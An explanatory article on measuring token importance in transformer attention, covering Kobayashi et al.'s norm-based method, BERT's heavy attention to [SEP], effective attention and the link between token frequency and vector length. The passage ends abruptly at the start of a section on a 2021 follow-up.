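# Value-vector norms and attention as a measure of token importance: Kobayashi et al. (2020) and after

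## Attention weights and the puzzle of the separator token

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose central component is attention. Attention updates the representation of each word in a text by mixing in information from the other words. For each word, it computes a set of weights, one per word in the text, that determine each one's share of the mixture. The weights are easy to extract and draw as a heat map, and researchers have for years read them as a ranking of importance, assuming that the word with the largest weight matters most.

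Each weight, though, multiplies a vector (a list of numbers), and what a word adds to the mixture depends on both. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) argued that most studies had looked at the weights and ignored the vectors, and they proposed a correction. They also wanted to explain an odd result in BERT, a language model from Google. In BERT's middle layers, the separator token, a marker with no meaning of its own, gets more weight than all the words together, apparently with little effect.

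### From tokens to weights

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises all of them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design. Each layer consists mainly of attention and a small feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, so information moves from one position to another only through attention.

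Attention itself consists of several heads that run side by side, each with its own learned matrices. A head computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. The query and the key serve for matching. The head takes the dot product of one position's query with every token's key (it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results), which gives one score per token. The value vector is what the head passes on. Writing q, k and v for the three vectors, α for the attention weight and o for the head's output at position i:

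αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The first line is the softmax function. In practice, the head first divides each score by the square root of the key vector's number of dimensions, to keep the scores in a workable range. Suppose a text has three tokens and their scores for some position are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The second line is a weighted average of the value vectors, which adds 0.67 times the first, 0.24 times the second and 0.09 times the third.

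Because the softmax divides by the total, the weights of a position always sum to 1. Only the differences between scores affect the weights, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 yield the same three weights as 2, 1 and 0. A head in which every match is poor therefore still distributes a total weight of 1. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a study of a simplified mathematical model of attention, likewise observes that heads that do not focus on the relevant token have to focus on irrelevant ones.

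After the heads compute their averages, the layer joins their outputs, multiplies them by another matrix, and adds the result to the input vector. Because of this addition, called the residual connection, attention only adds an increment to a token's earlier representation. If the increment were zero, the token's vector would leave the attention step unchanged apart from a rescaling.

### BERT and its special tokens

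In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a transformer to fill in gaps. They picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, replaced most of these with a mask symbol, and trained the network to predict the originals from the surrounding text. Words after a gap are as useful for this task as words before it, so every position in BERT can attend to every other. A generative model such as GPT predicts the next token, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Its designers block attention to later positions by setting those scores to minus infinity before the softmax.

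Most early research on attention maps used BERT-base, the smaller of the two BERT models. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all, and its token vectors are 768 numbers long.

BERT's input also contains two tokens that don't stand for words. [CLS], for "classification", comes first in every input. Devlin and colleagues gave BERT a second training task, which is to predict whether one stretch of text follows another or comes from elsewhere in the corpus, and BERT makes this prediction from the final vector at [CLS]. [SEP], the separator, has no job except to mark the end of each stretch of text, so an input with two stretches has two of them.

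### Reading importance off the weights

In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might have the side benefit of making models easier to interpret, and they showed attention maps in which particular heads seemed to follow the structure of a sentence. An attention map is a square grid with a row for each position, a column for each token and a weight in each cell. Kobayashi and colleagues later named the study of such maps weight-based analysis and stated its assumption that the larger a token's weight, the more it contributes to the output.

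One of the practice's successes concerns pronouns. Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, built an English–Russian translation model that also receives the previous sentence. Translating "it" into Russian requires knowing the grammatical gender of the noun it refers to, and that noun is often in the previous sentence. The word there that got the largest attention weight from "it" matched human judgements of what "it" referred to in 72% of cases. Always guessing the last noun gave 54%, and a program written for the purpose gave 77%.

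Studies of syntax gave similar results. Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, found attention heads that mark grammatical dependencies, the links between a word and the word it depends on. The workshop report *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019) describes an attempt to build whole syntax trees from attention weights. This often recovered noun phrases and short verb phrases but did worse on larger units.

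Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, then treated each of BERT-base's 144 heads as a ready-made parser, taking the other word with the largest weight as the head's answer for a given word. Head 8-10 (layer 8, head 10) matches direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best fixed-position rule, such as "always pick the word two places to the left". Another head connects determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for the best such rule. BERT had not been explicitly trained on grammar. These are the best cases, however, and across all dependencies together the best single head reached 34.5%, not far above the 26.3% of a trivial rule.

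A model may not rely on a pattern that is clear in its attention weights. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) used 473 short annotated sentences to search for heads that link a word to the participants in the situation it describes, and found two out of 144. In "He was becoming agitated", both heads give "he" a high weight at the position of "agitated". Kovaleva and colleagues then disabled heads one at a time, by forcing a head to give every token the same weight, and measured accuracy on a set of standard language tasks. Disabling either of the two heads did not lower accuracy. Disabling some other heads raised it, by up to 1.2 percentage points on a paraphrase task.

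A pruning experiment partly supports the opposite view. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from a translation model and lowered its BLEU score (a standard measure of translation quality) by only 0.15, but the heads with identifiable linguistic roles were the last to be pruned. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) still cites both findings, that some heads are specialised and that many are redundant.

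Clark and colleagues used attention weights to study what BERT had learned about language. They did not offer the weights as explanations of its predictions, a use that was already in dispute. Others have been less careful, and some still are. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on hidden backdoors in AI models, infers directly from a model's concentration of attention on a few tokens that the generated text depends strongly on them.

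### Half the attention on a separator

A result in the same study by Clark and colleagues makes this inference look doubtful. They ran BERT-base on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia, each at most 128 tokens long. Each segment consisted of two consecutive paragraphs in the format used in BERT's training: [CLS], first paragraph, [SEP], second paragraph, [SEP]. They masked no words and recorded the attention weights of all the heads.

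In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention goes to [SEP]. If the heads spread their attention evenly, two tokens out of 128 would get about 1.6% of it, so [SEP] gets more than thirty times its even share. Early layers favour [CLS], and the deepest ones favour periods and commas. A second version of BERT, for lower-case text, shows a similar pattern, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Kovaleva and colleagues saw much the same in BERT models after further training on particular tasks. The tokens that heads singled out wherever they occurred were almost exclusively [CLS] and [SEP]. Kovaleva and colleagues had expected some heads to single out nouns, verbs or negations in this way, but the weights on these were negligible by comparison.

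If attention weight means importance, [SEP] is the most important token in the text. The first explanation Clark and colleagues considered, that [SEP] gathers information about its whole paragraph for other positions to fetch, does not fit their measurements. If it were right, the heads should spread their weight widely over the paragraph when they compute the new vector for [SEP], but more than 90% of the weight goes to [SEP] tokens. By comparison, [CLS] does have to summarise the input, because its vector is used to judge whether two stretches of text belong together. In the last layer its weights are very broad, with an entropy of 3.89 nats, which is what an even spread over about 49 tokens would give.

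Clark and colleagues based their other interpretation on how specialised heads treat words outside their specialty. Head 8-10 links objects to verbs, so it has no link to make for a word that is not a noun, and most of that word's attention goes to [SEP]. They speculated that attention to special tokens works as a "no-op", an instruction that does nothing. The softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere, and [SEP] is always available because it occurs in every input and is never masked during training.

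An earlier version of this idea appeared in the pronoun study. In that translation model, most of the attention to the previous sentence went to the markers at its beginning and end. Voita and colleagues guessed that this let the model take no information from the context. They therefore counted only the weight on words as useful, excluding the markers and punctuation.

To test the no-op hypothesis, Clark and colleagues computed a gradient, which measures how fast the loss (the error in BERT's masked-word predictions) changes as a single attention weight changes. From layer 5 upward, where the weight on [SEP] also becomes high, the gradient for [SEP] becomes very small. They concluded that attending more or less to [SEP] hardly changes BERT's output, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

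This is good evidence, but for a narrower claim than it sounds. Kobayashi and colleagues restate it as a finding that changing the weights on [SEP] does not affect the predictions, but Clark and colleagues calculated a gradient and did not change any weights. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to one weight while all the others stay fixed. In a working head the weights sum to 1, so any weight taken from [SEP] must go to other tokens. Moving a weight of 0.1 from [SEP] to a verb changes the loss by roughly 0.1 times the difference between the two tokens' gradients, and the verb's gradient may not be small. The measurement therefore supports the claim that the weight on [SEP] has little effect there, but not that the same weight would be harmless on other tokens. If [SEP] serves as a place to put unneeded attention, moving that attention to other tokens might well do harm.

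Researchers who analyze attention weights take a large weight on a verb as a sign that the verb matters but discount a much larger weight on [SEP], although the same softmax produced both. When Clark and colleagues scored attention heads on grammar, they ignored [CLS] and [SEP] and reported that this made little difference to the accuracy of most heads. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, cautions more generally that conclusions drawn purely from word-to-word patterns do not seem warranted if attention to special tokens does matter when the model runs.

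The no-op hypothesis also describes a behaviour without explaining how it works. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors. When [SEP] receives more than half of the attention weight, its value vector has a larger coefficient than all the others combined, and the residual connection adds the result to the token's representation whether or not the head has anything to contribute. For the head to act as a no-op, something must keep that addition from mattering. Clark and colleagues reported attention weights and gradients but no measurements of the value vectors, which leaves open whether the explanation lies in the weights or in the vectors.

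## What a token adds to a head's output: weight times transformed vector

Kobayashi and colleagues rewrote the attention formula so that each token has its own term, to find out whether the explanation lies in the weights or in the vectors. This regroups the formula without changing what the model computes.

### Moving the output matrix inside the sum

Let xⱼ be the vector of token j as it enters the layer, a row of 768 numbers in BERT-base. A head turns it into a value vector by multiplying it by a learned matrix Wⱽ and adding a learned constant vector bⱽ, called a bias:

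v(x) = xWⱽ + bⱽ

The value vector has 64 numbers, a twelfth of 768, because twelve heads share the work. The layer then multiplies the heads' joined averages by the output matrix. Multiplying each head's average by its own block of 64 rows and adding the twelve products gives the same result. Each head therefore has its own part of the output matrix, Wᴼ, and its output at position i is

yᵢ = (Σⱼ αᵢⱼ v(xⱼ)) Wᴼ

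Matrix multiplication is linear, which means that multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. So Wᴼ can move inside the sum:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

The transformed vector f(xⱼ) does not depend on i. A token has one transformed vector per head, and each position in the text takes its own multiple of it. (The layer also adds one fixed bias after summing the heads. Kobayashi and colleagues leave it out because it is the same whatever the tokens are.)

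Kobayashi et al. (2020) propose measuring a token's contribution by ‖αf(x)‖, the length of the vector that the head adds for that token. Because α is never negative, this equals α‖f(x)‖, the attention weight times the length of the transformed vector, or value-weighted attention for short. It is also how far the head's output would move if one deleted that token's term and left the others unchanged. Ranking tokens by α alone gives the same order only if all the transformed vectors are about equally long.

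Suppose a head attends to three tokens, A, B and C, and the transformed vectors have two numbers instead of 768:

| Token | α | f(x) | αf(x) | ‖αf(x)‖ | Share of summed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) | 0.08 | 14% |
| B | 0.15 | (2, 0) | (0.30, 0) | 0.30 | 52% |
| C | 0.05 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.20) | 0.20 | 34% |

The head's output is the sum of the three weighted vectors, (0.38, 0.20). A heat map of the weights would show A as dominant, with 80% of the attention, but A's weighted vector is the shortest of the three and makes up 14% of their summed length. The lengths add up to 0.58, but the output is only 0.43 long because the vectors do not all point the same way.

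The same regrouping works for a whole layer. The layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so one can collect everything that token j sends to position i through all the heads, and the score becomes

‖Σₕ αʰᵢⱼ fʰ(xⱼ)‖

where h runs over the heads. The addition comes before the measurement of length. If one head adds (0.3, 0) from a token and another adds (−0.3, 0), the token's score for the layer is zero, although it has a score of 0.3 in each head. The usual weight-based practice of adding up a token's attention weights over the heads can't register this, since weights are never negative. Kobayashi and colleagues used the layer form in their translation experiments. For BERT they measured single heads and averaged the lengths, so their layer figures for BERT don't take account of heads that offset each other. Both forms cover the attention step alone, without the residual connection.

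### Why the value vector is the wrong thing to measure

A simpler approach is to measure the length of v without applying the output matrix. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), which relates attention to an older mathematical model of memory, takes this approach. It suggests that forcing all value vectors to have the same length would let people read attention weights intuitively, as measures of token importance.

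But two models can compute the same thing with value vectors of different lengths. Doubling every number in a head's Wⱽ and bⱽ and halving every number in its Wᴼ makes all the head's value vectors twice as long but leaves its output unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes this rescaling for any positive factor, with a separate factor for each head. Newer designs also allow it, though in grouped-query attention, where several heads share one set of keys and values, the heads in a group must use the same factor.

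If rescaling were the only freedom, the ranking of tokens within a head would survive and only comparisons between heads would suffer. But the freedom is much larger. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that one can multiply Wⱽ by any invertible matrix R, provided one also multiplies Wᴼ by the inverse of R:

(vR)(R⁻¹Wᴼ) = vWᴼ

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) counts one such symmetry for each head, so each of BERT-base's 144 heads could have its own R, a 64-by-64 matrix.

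This can reverse a ranking of tokens by value-vector length. Suppose Wᴼ leaves vectors unchanged in the example, so the value vectors of B and C equal their transformed vectors, (2, 0) and (0, 4), and B's is half as long as C's. If R multiplies the first number by 4, the value vectors become (8, 0) and (0, 4), and B's is now twice as long as C's. The new output matrix divides the first number by 4 again, so the transformed vectors are still (2, 0) and (0, 4). Two models with identical outputs on every text can therefore differ in which token has the longer value vector, although ‖f(x)‖ must be the same in both.

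A head's output determines only the product WⱽWᴼ, as *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* concludes. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), which studies how to match separately trained models, therefore treats this product, the OV circuit, as part of the standard description of a head. The transformed vector depends on Wⱽ and Wᴼ only through combinations that R does not change.

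In any one trained model, ‖v‖ has a definite value, and it may be a fair stand-in for ‖f(x)‖ if Wᴼ stretches all value vectors by about the same factor, which needs to be checked for each head. Making all value vectors equally long doesn't solve the problem, because Wᴼ is applied afterwards and can stretch them by different amounts.

### Where the differences in length come from

This would not matter in practice if the transformed vectors in a head were all about the same length. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this by running BERT-base on 992 of the Wikipedia segments from Clark and colleagues' study and recording ‖f(x)‖ for every token in every head. They summarised the spread by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, and did the same for ‖x‖, the length of the vectors that enter each layer.

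| | Coefficient of variation | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖f(x)‖, average over heads | 0.22 | | |
| ‖f(x)‖, most varied head (layer 2, head 4) | 0.37 | 0.96 | 12.66 |
| ‖f(x)‖, least varied head (layer 2, head 7) | 0.12 | 1.35 | 6.15 |
| ‖x‖, average over layers | 0.12 | | |
| ‖x‖, most varied layer (12) | 0.23 | 4.13 | 32.84 |
| ‖x‖, least varied layer (7) | 0.06 | 11.87 | 23.03 |

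A coefficient of 0.22 means that lengths between 0.78 and 1.22 times the head's average are typical. But the longest transformed vector is thirteen times as long as the shortest in the most varied head, and more than four times as long in the least varied head. Two tokens with equal attention weights can therefore contribute quite different amounts to a head's output.

An earlier Japanese version of the study, *ベクトル⻑に基づく自己注意機構の解析* (小林, 栗林 and colleagues, 2020), gave a higher figure, 0.34. That figure appears to pool the lengths from all 144 heads, so it also includes differences between the heads' averages. Those differences don't affect how tokens compare within a head, so 0.22 is the better figure for that comparison.

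Most of the variation in ‖f(x)‖ seems to arise in f, since the lengths of the incoming vectors, ‖x‖, vary about half as much. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the evenness of ‖x‖ to layer normalisation, a step at the end of each layer that rescales every token's vector to a standard size before a learned adjustment.

They looked for it in the singular values of f, which are stretching factors. For example, the matrix that turns (a, b) into (3a, b) has singular values 3 and 1. It triples a vector along the first axis, leaves one along the second axis unchanged, and stretches all others by a factor between 1 and 3. Every matrix has singular values, each belonging to one of a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest and smallest are the most and least the matrix can scale a vector's length. Since f also adds a bias, Kobayashi and colleagues first appended a 1 to every vector, which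 turns the bias into one more row of the matrix.

Kobayashi et al. picked one head at random from each layer. In each head, the largest singular value of f was at least 1.8 times the smallest, so f can map two vectors of equal length to vectors of clearly different lengths, depending on their directions. They concluded that the spread in ‖f(x)‖ comes mainly from f.

The ratio of 1.8 can only refer to f's nonzero singular values, so it understates how much f can shorten a vector. f maps 768 numbers to 768 numbers through a value vector of only 64, so it maps at least 704 directions to zero. Apart from the bias, a token whose vector lies mostly in those directions contributes very little to that head's output. Kobayashi and colleagues also set the 1.8, a ratio of extremes, beside the ordinary variation in ‖x‖, from 0.88 to 1.12 times the average. These are different kinds of range, and the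 extremes of ‖x‖ differ by a factor of nearly 2 even in the least varied layer.

The coefficients of variation are a better basis for the conclusion. If the length of the incoming vector and the factor by which f stretches it varied independently, the squares of their coefficients would add up to roughly the square of the coefficient for the transformed vector's length. That square is 0.048 (0.22²), and the incoming vector's length accounts for 0.014 (0.12²) of it, which leaves about 70% of the variation to the stretching. This is a rough estimate from averages, but it agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' conclusion.

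The length of a token's transformed vector also depends on the head. Each head has its own learned Wⱽ and Wᴼ, so the same incoming vector can come out long in one head and short in another. A correction to the attention weights therefore has to use each head's own f.

### Effective attention

In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues had already proposed a way to correct attention weights for what happens after them. They asked whether one could work out a head's attention weights from its output. They argued that if several sets of weights give exactly the same output, explanations based on the weights may be unwarranted.

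The transformed vectors of a text form the rows of a matrix T (Brunner and colleagues leave out the bias). The head's output at a position is that position's row of weights multiplied by T. The changes to the weights that don't affect this product form the left null space of T. In the example, B's transformed vector is exactly twenty times A's, so adding 0.02 to A's weight and subtracting 0.001 from B's leaves the output at (0.38, 0.20). Any other change in the proportion 20 to −1 also leaves the output the same.

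Brunner and colleagues split the row of weights into a part that lies in the null space and a part perpendicular to it, and keep only the second, which they call effective attention. For A, B and C, this changes the weights from 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to about 0.009, 0.190 and 0.050, which produce the same output, (0.38, 0.20). A loses nearly all its weight because the method assigns most of A and B's joint contribution to B, which has the longer vector. The new weights add up to 0.25 rather than 1, and in other cases some of them are negative.

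Brunner and colleagues tried this on BERT-base with Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia segments. The average attention to [SEP] no longer peaked in the middle layers, and the sharp peak on punctuation in layers 10 to 12 also disappeared. They concluded that the weight behind the [SEP] peak is irrelevant to the output of the middle layers. This supports the no-op hypothesis without using gradients.

The method depends on the length of the text, however. The null space contains something other than zero only if some transformed vectors are combinations of others. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) gives its dimension as the number of tokens minus the rank of T, which is the number of independent rows. All the transformed vectors of a head come from value vectors of 64 numbers, so the rank can't exceed 64. A text of 128 tokens therefore has a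 null space of at least 64 dimensions, and one of 512 tokens has at least 448. With fewer than 64 tokens, the transformed vectors are normally all independent, so any change to the weights changes the head's output, and effective attention is identical to the raw weights. Brunner and colleagues measured a correlation of 1 between the two up to that length and a falling correlation beyond it.

The example shows why this is a weakness. If the text contained only A and C, neither vector would be a multiple of the other, so effective attention would leave A's weight unchanged, even if A's vector were a thousand times shorter. The method removes only weight that has no effect, so weight with a small effect remains.

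Kobayashi and colleagues compare effective attention with ‖αf(x)‖ in an appendix. For each method, they plot the correlation between its scores and the raw attention weights against text length. Effective attention coincides with the raw weights on short texts, while ‖αf(x)‖ differs from them at every length. This shows where the two methods differ from the weights but not which method is right, so the argument for ‖αf(x)‖ still depends on the decomposition of the output.

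They also object that effective attention treats f and x as either cancelling a weight or not. This objection is fair for C, whose effective weight is still 0.050 regardless of its vector's length of 4. B therefore appears almost four times as important as C, although B's weighted vector is only one and a half times as long. The objection is less fair for A and B, because the difference in their vectors' lengths determines how the method divides the weight between them.

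A later variant tries to restore weights that add up to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) removes only the ineffective changes that also leave the total unchanged, and calls the result efficient attention. The three-token example has no such changes, because adding 0.02 to A and taking 0.001 from B alters the total, so efficient attention would give A its full 0.80 back. Brunner and colleagues had considered and rejected this option, arguing that T alone determines which weight affects the output.

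Their proof that weights are not unique accounts for the softmax's constraints. The alternative weights must add up to 1, which removes one dimension from the null space, and none may be negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any remaining direction keeps them all positive. With 66 or more tokens, infinitely many valid sets of weights therefore give the same output. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* adds a stricter condition, that the head's queries and keys must be able to produce the alternative weights, so fewer alternatives qualify.

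This result also applies to norm-based analysis. A different set of weights would give different values of ‖αf(x)‖ for the same output, so these values can't be recovered from the output alone. They measure how the head built its output from the weights it actually used.

### What a gradient leaves out

Some researchers prefer gradients to attention weights because a gradient reflects what happens to the output. Kobayashi and colleagues object that a gradient with respect to the summed vectors, like the weights, ignores the size of those vectors. If y = Σαf(x), the gradient of y with respect to one of the vectors f(x) is α. In the example, this gradient is 0.80 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.05 for C, which gives the original ranking by attention weight. A's gradient measures how strongly the output would respond to a change in A's vector, regardless of how small that vector is.

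They present this as a simplified, linear case. The gradient methods they had in mind differentiate with respect to x, the vector that enters the layer, so the gradient also includes how WⱽWᴼ stretches x and how x affects the attention weights. It still leaves out the size of x.

The objection does not apply to the gradient in Clark and colleagues' study of [SEP], because they differentiated with respect to the attention weight α. The derivative of y with respect to α is the transformed vector f(x), so their gradient is the dot product of f(x) with a second vector, which describes how the loss responds to the head's output. The gradient therefore depends on the length of f(x) but does not include α as a factor. Clark and colleagues found tiny gradients for [SEP] from layer 5 upward, which could be explained by a very short f(x), a long f(x) at right angles to that second vector, or a loss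 that hardly responds to the head's output. Telling these apart requires measuring the transformed vectors of [SEP] directly.

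## Special tokens, punctuation and frequent words in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues measured this in all 144 heads of BERT-base, on the same 992 Wikipedia segments, which average 122 tokens. They used the uncased model, which converts all text to lower case, and sorted the tokens into four categories: [CLS], [SEP], periods and commas, and all other tokens.

### Large weights, small contributions

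For each layer, Kobayashi et al. added up the attention weights that each category's tokens receive, then averaged the totals over positions, texts and the layer's twelve heads. The four averages add up to 1. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, [CLS] would get about 0.8%, the two [SEP] tokens 1.6%, periods and commas 8%, and the other tokens 89%. In BERT the first three categories get far more, as Clark and colleagues had already found.

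They then repeated the calculation with ‖αf(x)‖ in place of α and found that the contributions of [CLS], [SEP], periods and commas are generally small, although their weights are large. Both calculations use the same weights and averaging, so the difference has to come from the lengths of the transformed vectors.

Kobayashi and colleagues call this result more intuitive. They argue that special tokens and punctuation carry little linguistic information and so should not help much with BERT's training tasks. But agreement with intuition is weak support for a method. A large contribution from either could also have made sense, since a comma can mark where a clause ends and [SEP] marks the boundary between the two texts BERT has to compare. The better argument for the norm-based figures is that they measure the vectors the attention head actually adds.

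The small contribution found for [CLS] refers to what it passes on to other positions, not what it collects from them. A token can supply very little to other positions and still be important because it collects information from them.

### How a head adds almost nothing

Short transformed vectors would explain how [SEP] can take more than half of the attention and still serve as a no-op.

Suppose a head's transformed vectors are 5 units long for words and 1 unit long for [SEP]. If the head gives words 0.9 of its attention and [SEP] 0.1, the output it adds to the token's representation can be up to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 units long. If it gives [SEP] 0.9 and the words 0.1, the output can't be longer than 1.4. Attention to [SEP] keeps the output small because [SEP]'s own vector is short and because the weights sum to 1, so more weight on [SEP] leaves less for the longer vectors of the words.

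For this reason, a small contribution from [SEP] doesn't mean that the head would work equally well without it. If [SEP] were removed, the softmax would distribute its attention weight of 0.9 among the words, and the head's output could grow from at most 1.4 units to 5. The score ‖αf(x)‖ leaves out this redistribution, so [SEP] may score low and still strongly affect the size of the head's output.

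The no-op is also only approximate. In the head whose vectors vary least in length, the shortest vector is 1.35 and the longest is 6.15. Even if [SEP] had the shortest vector, it would contribute about 1.2 with nine tenths of the attention, while the longest vector would contribute about 0.6 with the remaining tenth. In heads with so little variation, a short vector can't completely offset a large attention weight.

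Short vectors also help explain the tiny gradients for [SEP], though the lengths alone can't show how much of the drop in gradient size they account for.

### What the rank correlations measure

Kobayashi and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation between α and ‖f(x)‖ for each category. This statistic ranks the data by each quantity and compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

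| Token category | Pairs of α and ‖f(x)‖ | Share of all pairs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 17.4 million | 0.8% | −0.34 |
| [SEP] | 34.9 million | 1.6% | −0.69 |
| Periods and commas | 182.8 million | 8.4% | −0.25 |
| Other tokens | 1,944.9 million | 89.2% | −0.06 |

Larger weights clearly tend to go with shorter vectors for [SEP], but there is almost no relation for ordinary tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues describe [CLS], [SEP], periods and commas as all "highly inversely correlated", which is fair only for [SEP]. Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, which is 48% for [SEP], 12% for [CLS] and only 6% for periods and commas.

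An appendix to the paper describes these figures as correlations between a token's average weight and the average of its weighted length, ‖αf(x)‖, which differs from the description in the table's caption. If the appendix is right, [SEP] contributes less in total where its weight is larger. That is a much stronger claim than the one that follows from the caption, that [SEP]'s vectors are shorter where its weight is larger.

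The caption is almost certainly right. The appendix describes averaging over all the positions that attend to a token, which would leave one pair for each token in each head. With one [CLS] in each of 992 sequences and 144 heads, that comes to 142,848 pairs, but the table has 17.4 million, which is exactly the number obtained by counting every position's weight on [CLS] separately. If the appendix were right, the correlation for ordinary tokens should also be strongly positive, not −0.06, because ‖αf(x)‖ contains α as a factor and α varies much more than ‖f(x)‖.

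The millions of pairs overstate the amount of evidence. A token has only one transformed vector in each head, so that vector's length appears in the data about 122 times, once for every position that attends to the token. The 34.9 million pairs for [SEP] come from 285,696 vectors. Those vectors come from only 144 heads of one trained network, and a head may well treat [SEP] in much the same way in every text.

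The correlation is also harder to interpret because it is calculated over all heads together, and heads differ. For example, one head might have only short transformed vectors and attend mostly to [SEP], while another has only long ones and attends mostly to words. Pooling these two heads would give a negative correlation for [SEP], even if its vector were as long as any other within each head. The attention weights would then still rank the tokens within each head correctly.

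The results for ordinary tokens make this explanation less likely. In the imagined pair of heads, words get more weight in the head with longer vectors, so the correlation between weight and length should be positive for words, but in BERT it is −0.06. Kobayashi and colleagues also mapped the average weight and average length in each of the 144 heads. For [SEP], the two maps are nearly opposite in almost all heads. [CLS] and punctuation show a similar pattern, but the maps for ordinary tokens show no strong relation. Dividing each token's vector length by the average length in its head before calculating the correlation would test the explanation more directly.

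A rank correlation also uses only the order of the values. If [SEP]'s weight rose from 0.5 to 0.9 across a set of heads while its length fell from 5.1 to 5.0, the correlation would be −1, but [SEP]'s contribution would still rise from 2.55 to 4.5. The correlation of −0.69 therefore doesn't show by itself that weight and length cancel out. The evidence for that is the layer averages, in which [SEP]'s contribution is small.

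The correlation also doesn't explain why BERT learned this arrangement. Training may have shortened [SEP]'s vectors to give heads a place for unused attention, or heads may have come to use [SEP] because its vectors were already short. The finished model is compatible with both explanations, so telling them apart would require tracking the attention weights and vector lengths during training.

### Frequent words

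Special tokens and punctuation marks are also very common, so Kobayashi and colleagues suspected that BERT limits the contribution of frequent and uninformative tokens in general by giving them short transformed vectors.

They tested this by ranking the tokens in BERT's vocabulary by frequency, with rank 1 for the most frequent. Google had not released BERT's training data, so they reproduced it and counted the frequencies there. For every occurrence of a token in the 992 sequences, they then took the average over the 144 heads of both the attention weight it receives and the length of its transformed vector.

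The rank correlation between a token's frequency rank and the length of its transformed vector was 0.75. High ranks belong to rare tokens, so rarer tokens tend to have longer vectors. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. In an earlier version of the paper, Kobayashi et al. took the ranks from the numbering of BERT's vocabulary and found nearly the same correlations, 0.75 for length and −0.08 for weight. They concluded that BERT reduces the contribution of frequent tokens through the length of the vectors and not through the attention weights.

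Leaving out the special tokens, periods and commas lowers the correlation with length only from 0.75 to 0.69, so the conclusion about length does not depend on a few extreme tokens. The conclusion about weights holds up less well. The correlation with attention weight rises from 0.06 to 0.28, which means that among the remaining tokens, rarer ones get somewhat more attention.

The likely reason is that the excluded tokens hide this tendency. They make up about a tenth of all tokens in the texts and have both the highest frequencies and very large weights, so including them cancels most of the relation that holds for the other tokens. For ordinary words, weight and length work in the same direction, and length shows the stronger relation. The explanation for [SEP] therefore doesn't simply extend to "the" or "of", because [SEP] combines a large weight with a short vector, while common words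 tend to have short vectors without unusually large weights.

An analysis based on attention weights would therefore overestimate the contribution of common words, though probably by less than that of special tokens. If "the" and "volcano" receive the same weight from some position, "volcano" will usually contribute more to the output.

Most of the variation in length comes from f, so a head can shorten the vectors of common words only if those vectors tend to enter the layer pointing in directions that f stretches less. Frequency, or something closely related to it, must therefore affect the direction of a token's vector.

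The correlation of 0.75 does not show that frequency itself is responsible. The most frequent English words are mostly articles, prepositions, conjunctions and pronouns. They carry relatively little information about a text's subject and occur in many different contexts. Any of these properties could produce a correlation with frequency. Comparing common nouns with rare prepositions, or equally frequent words that differ in predictability, could help separate these explanations.

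Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over 144 heads is a further limitation. Some heads have much longer vectors than others and therefore more influence on the average, so the pattern could be strong in a few of these heads and weak or absent elsewhere. An average also can't show whether a head that specialises in, say, determiners gives them long vectors, as one might expect if it passes on information about them.

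Finally, the correlation shows that frequent tokens contribute less to the heads' outputs in BERT, but not that the model's performance depends on these smaller contributions. Nobody tested this by lengthening the vectors of common words and checking whether predictions became worse.

### Other sizes and other training runs

In a follow-up, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) covered many more models but measured something slightly different. They asked how much of a token's new vector comes from the other tokens in the text and how much from the token itself. They call the first share the context-mixing ratio and calculated it for attention alone, for attention with the residual connection, and for both with layer normalisation.

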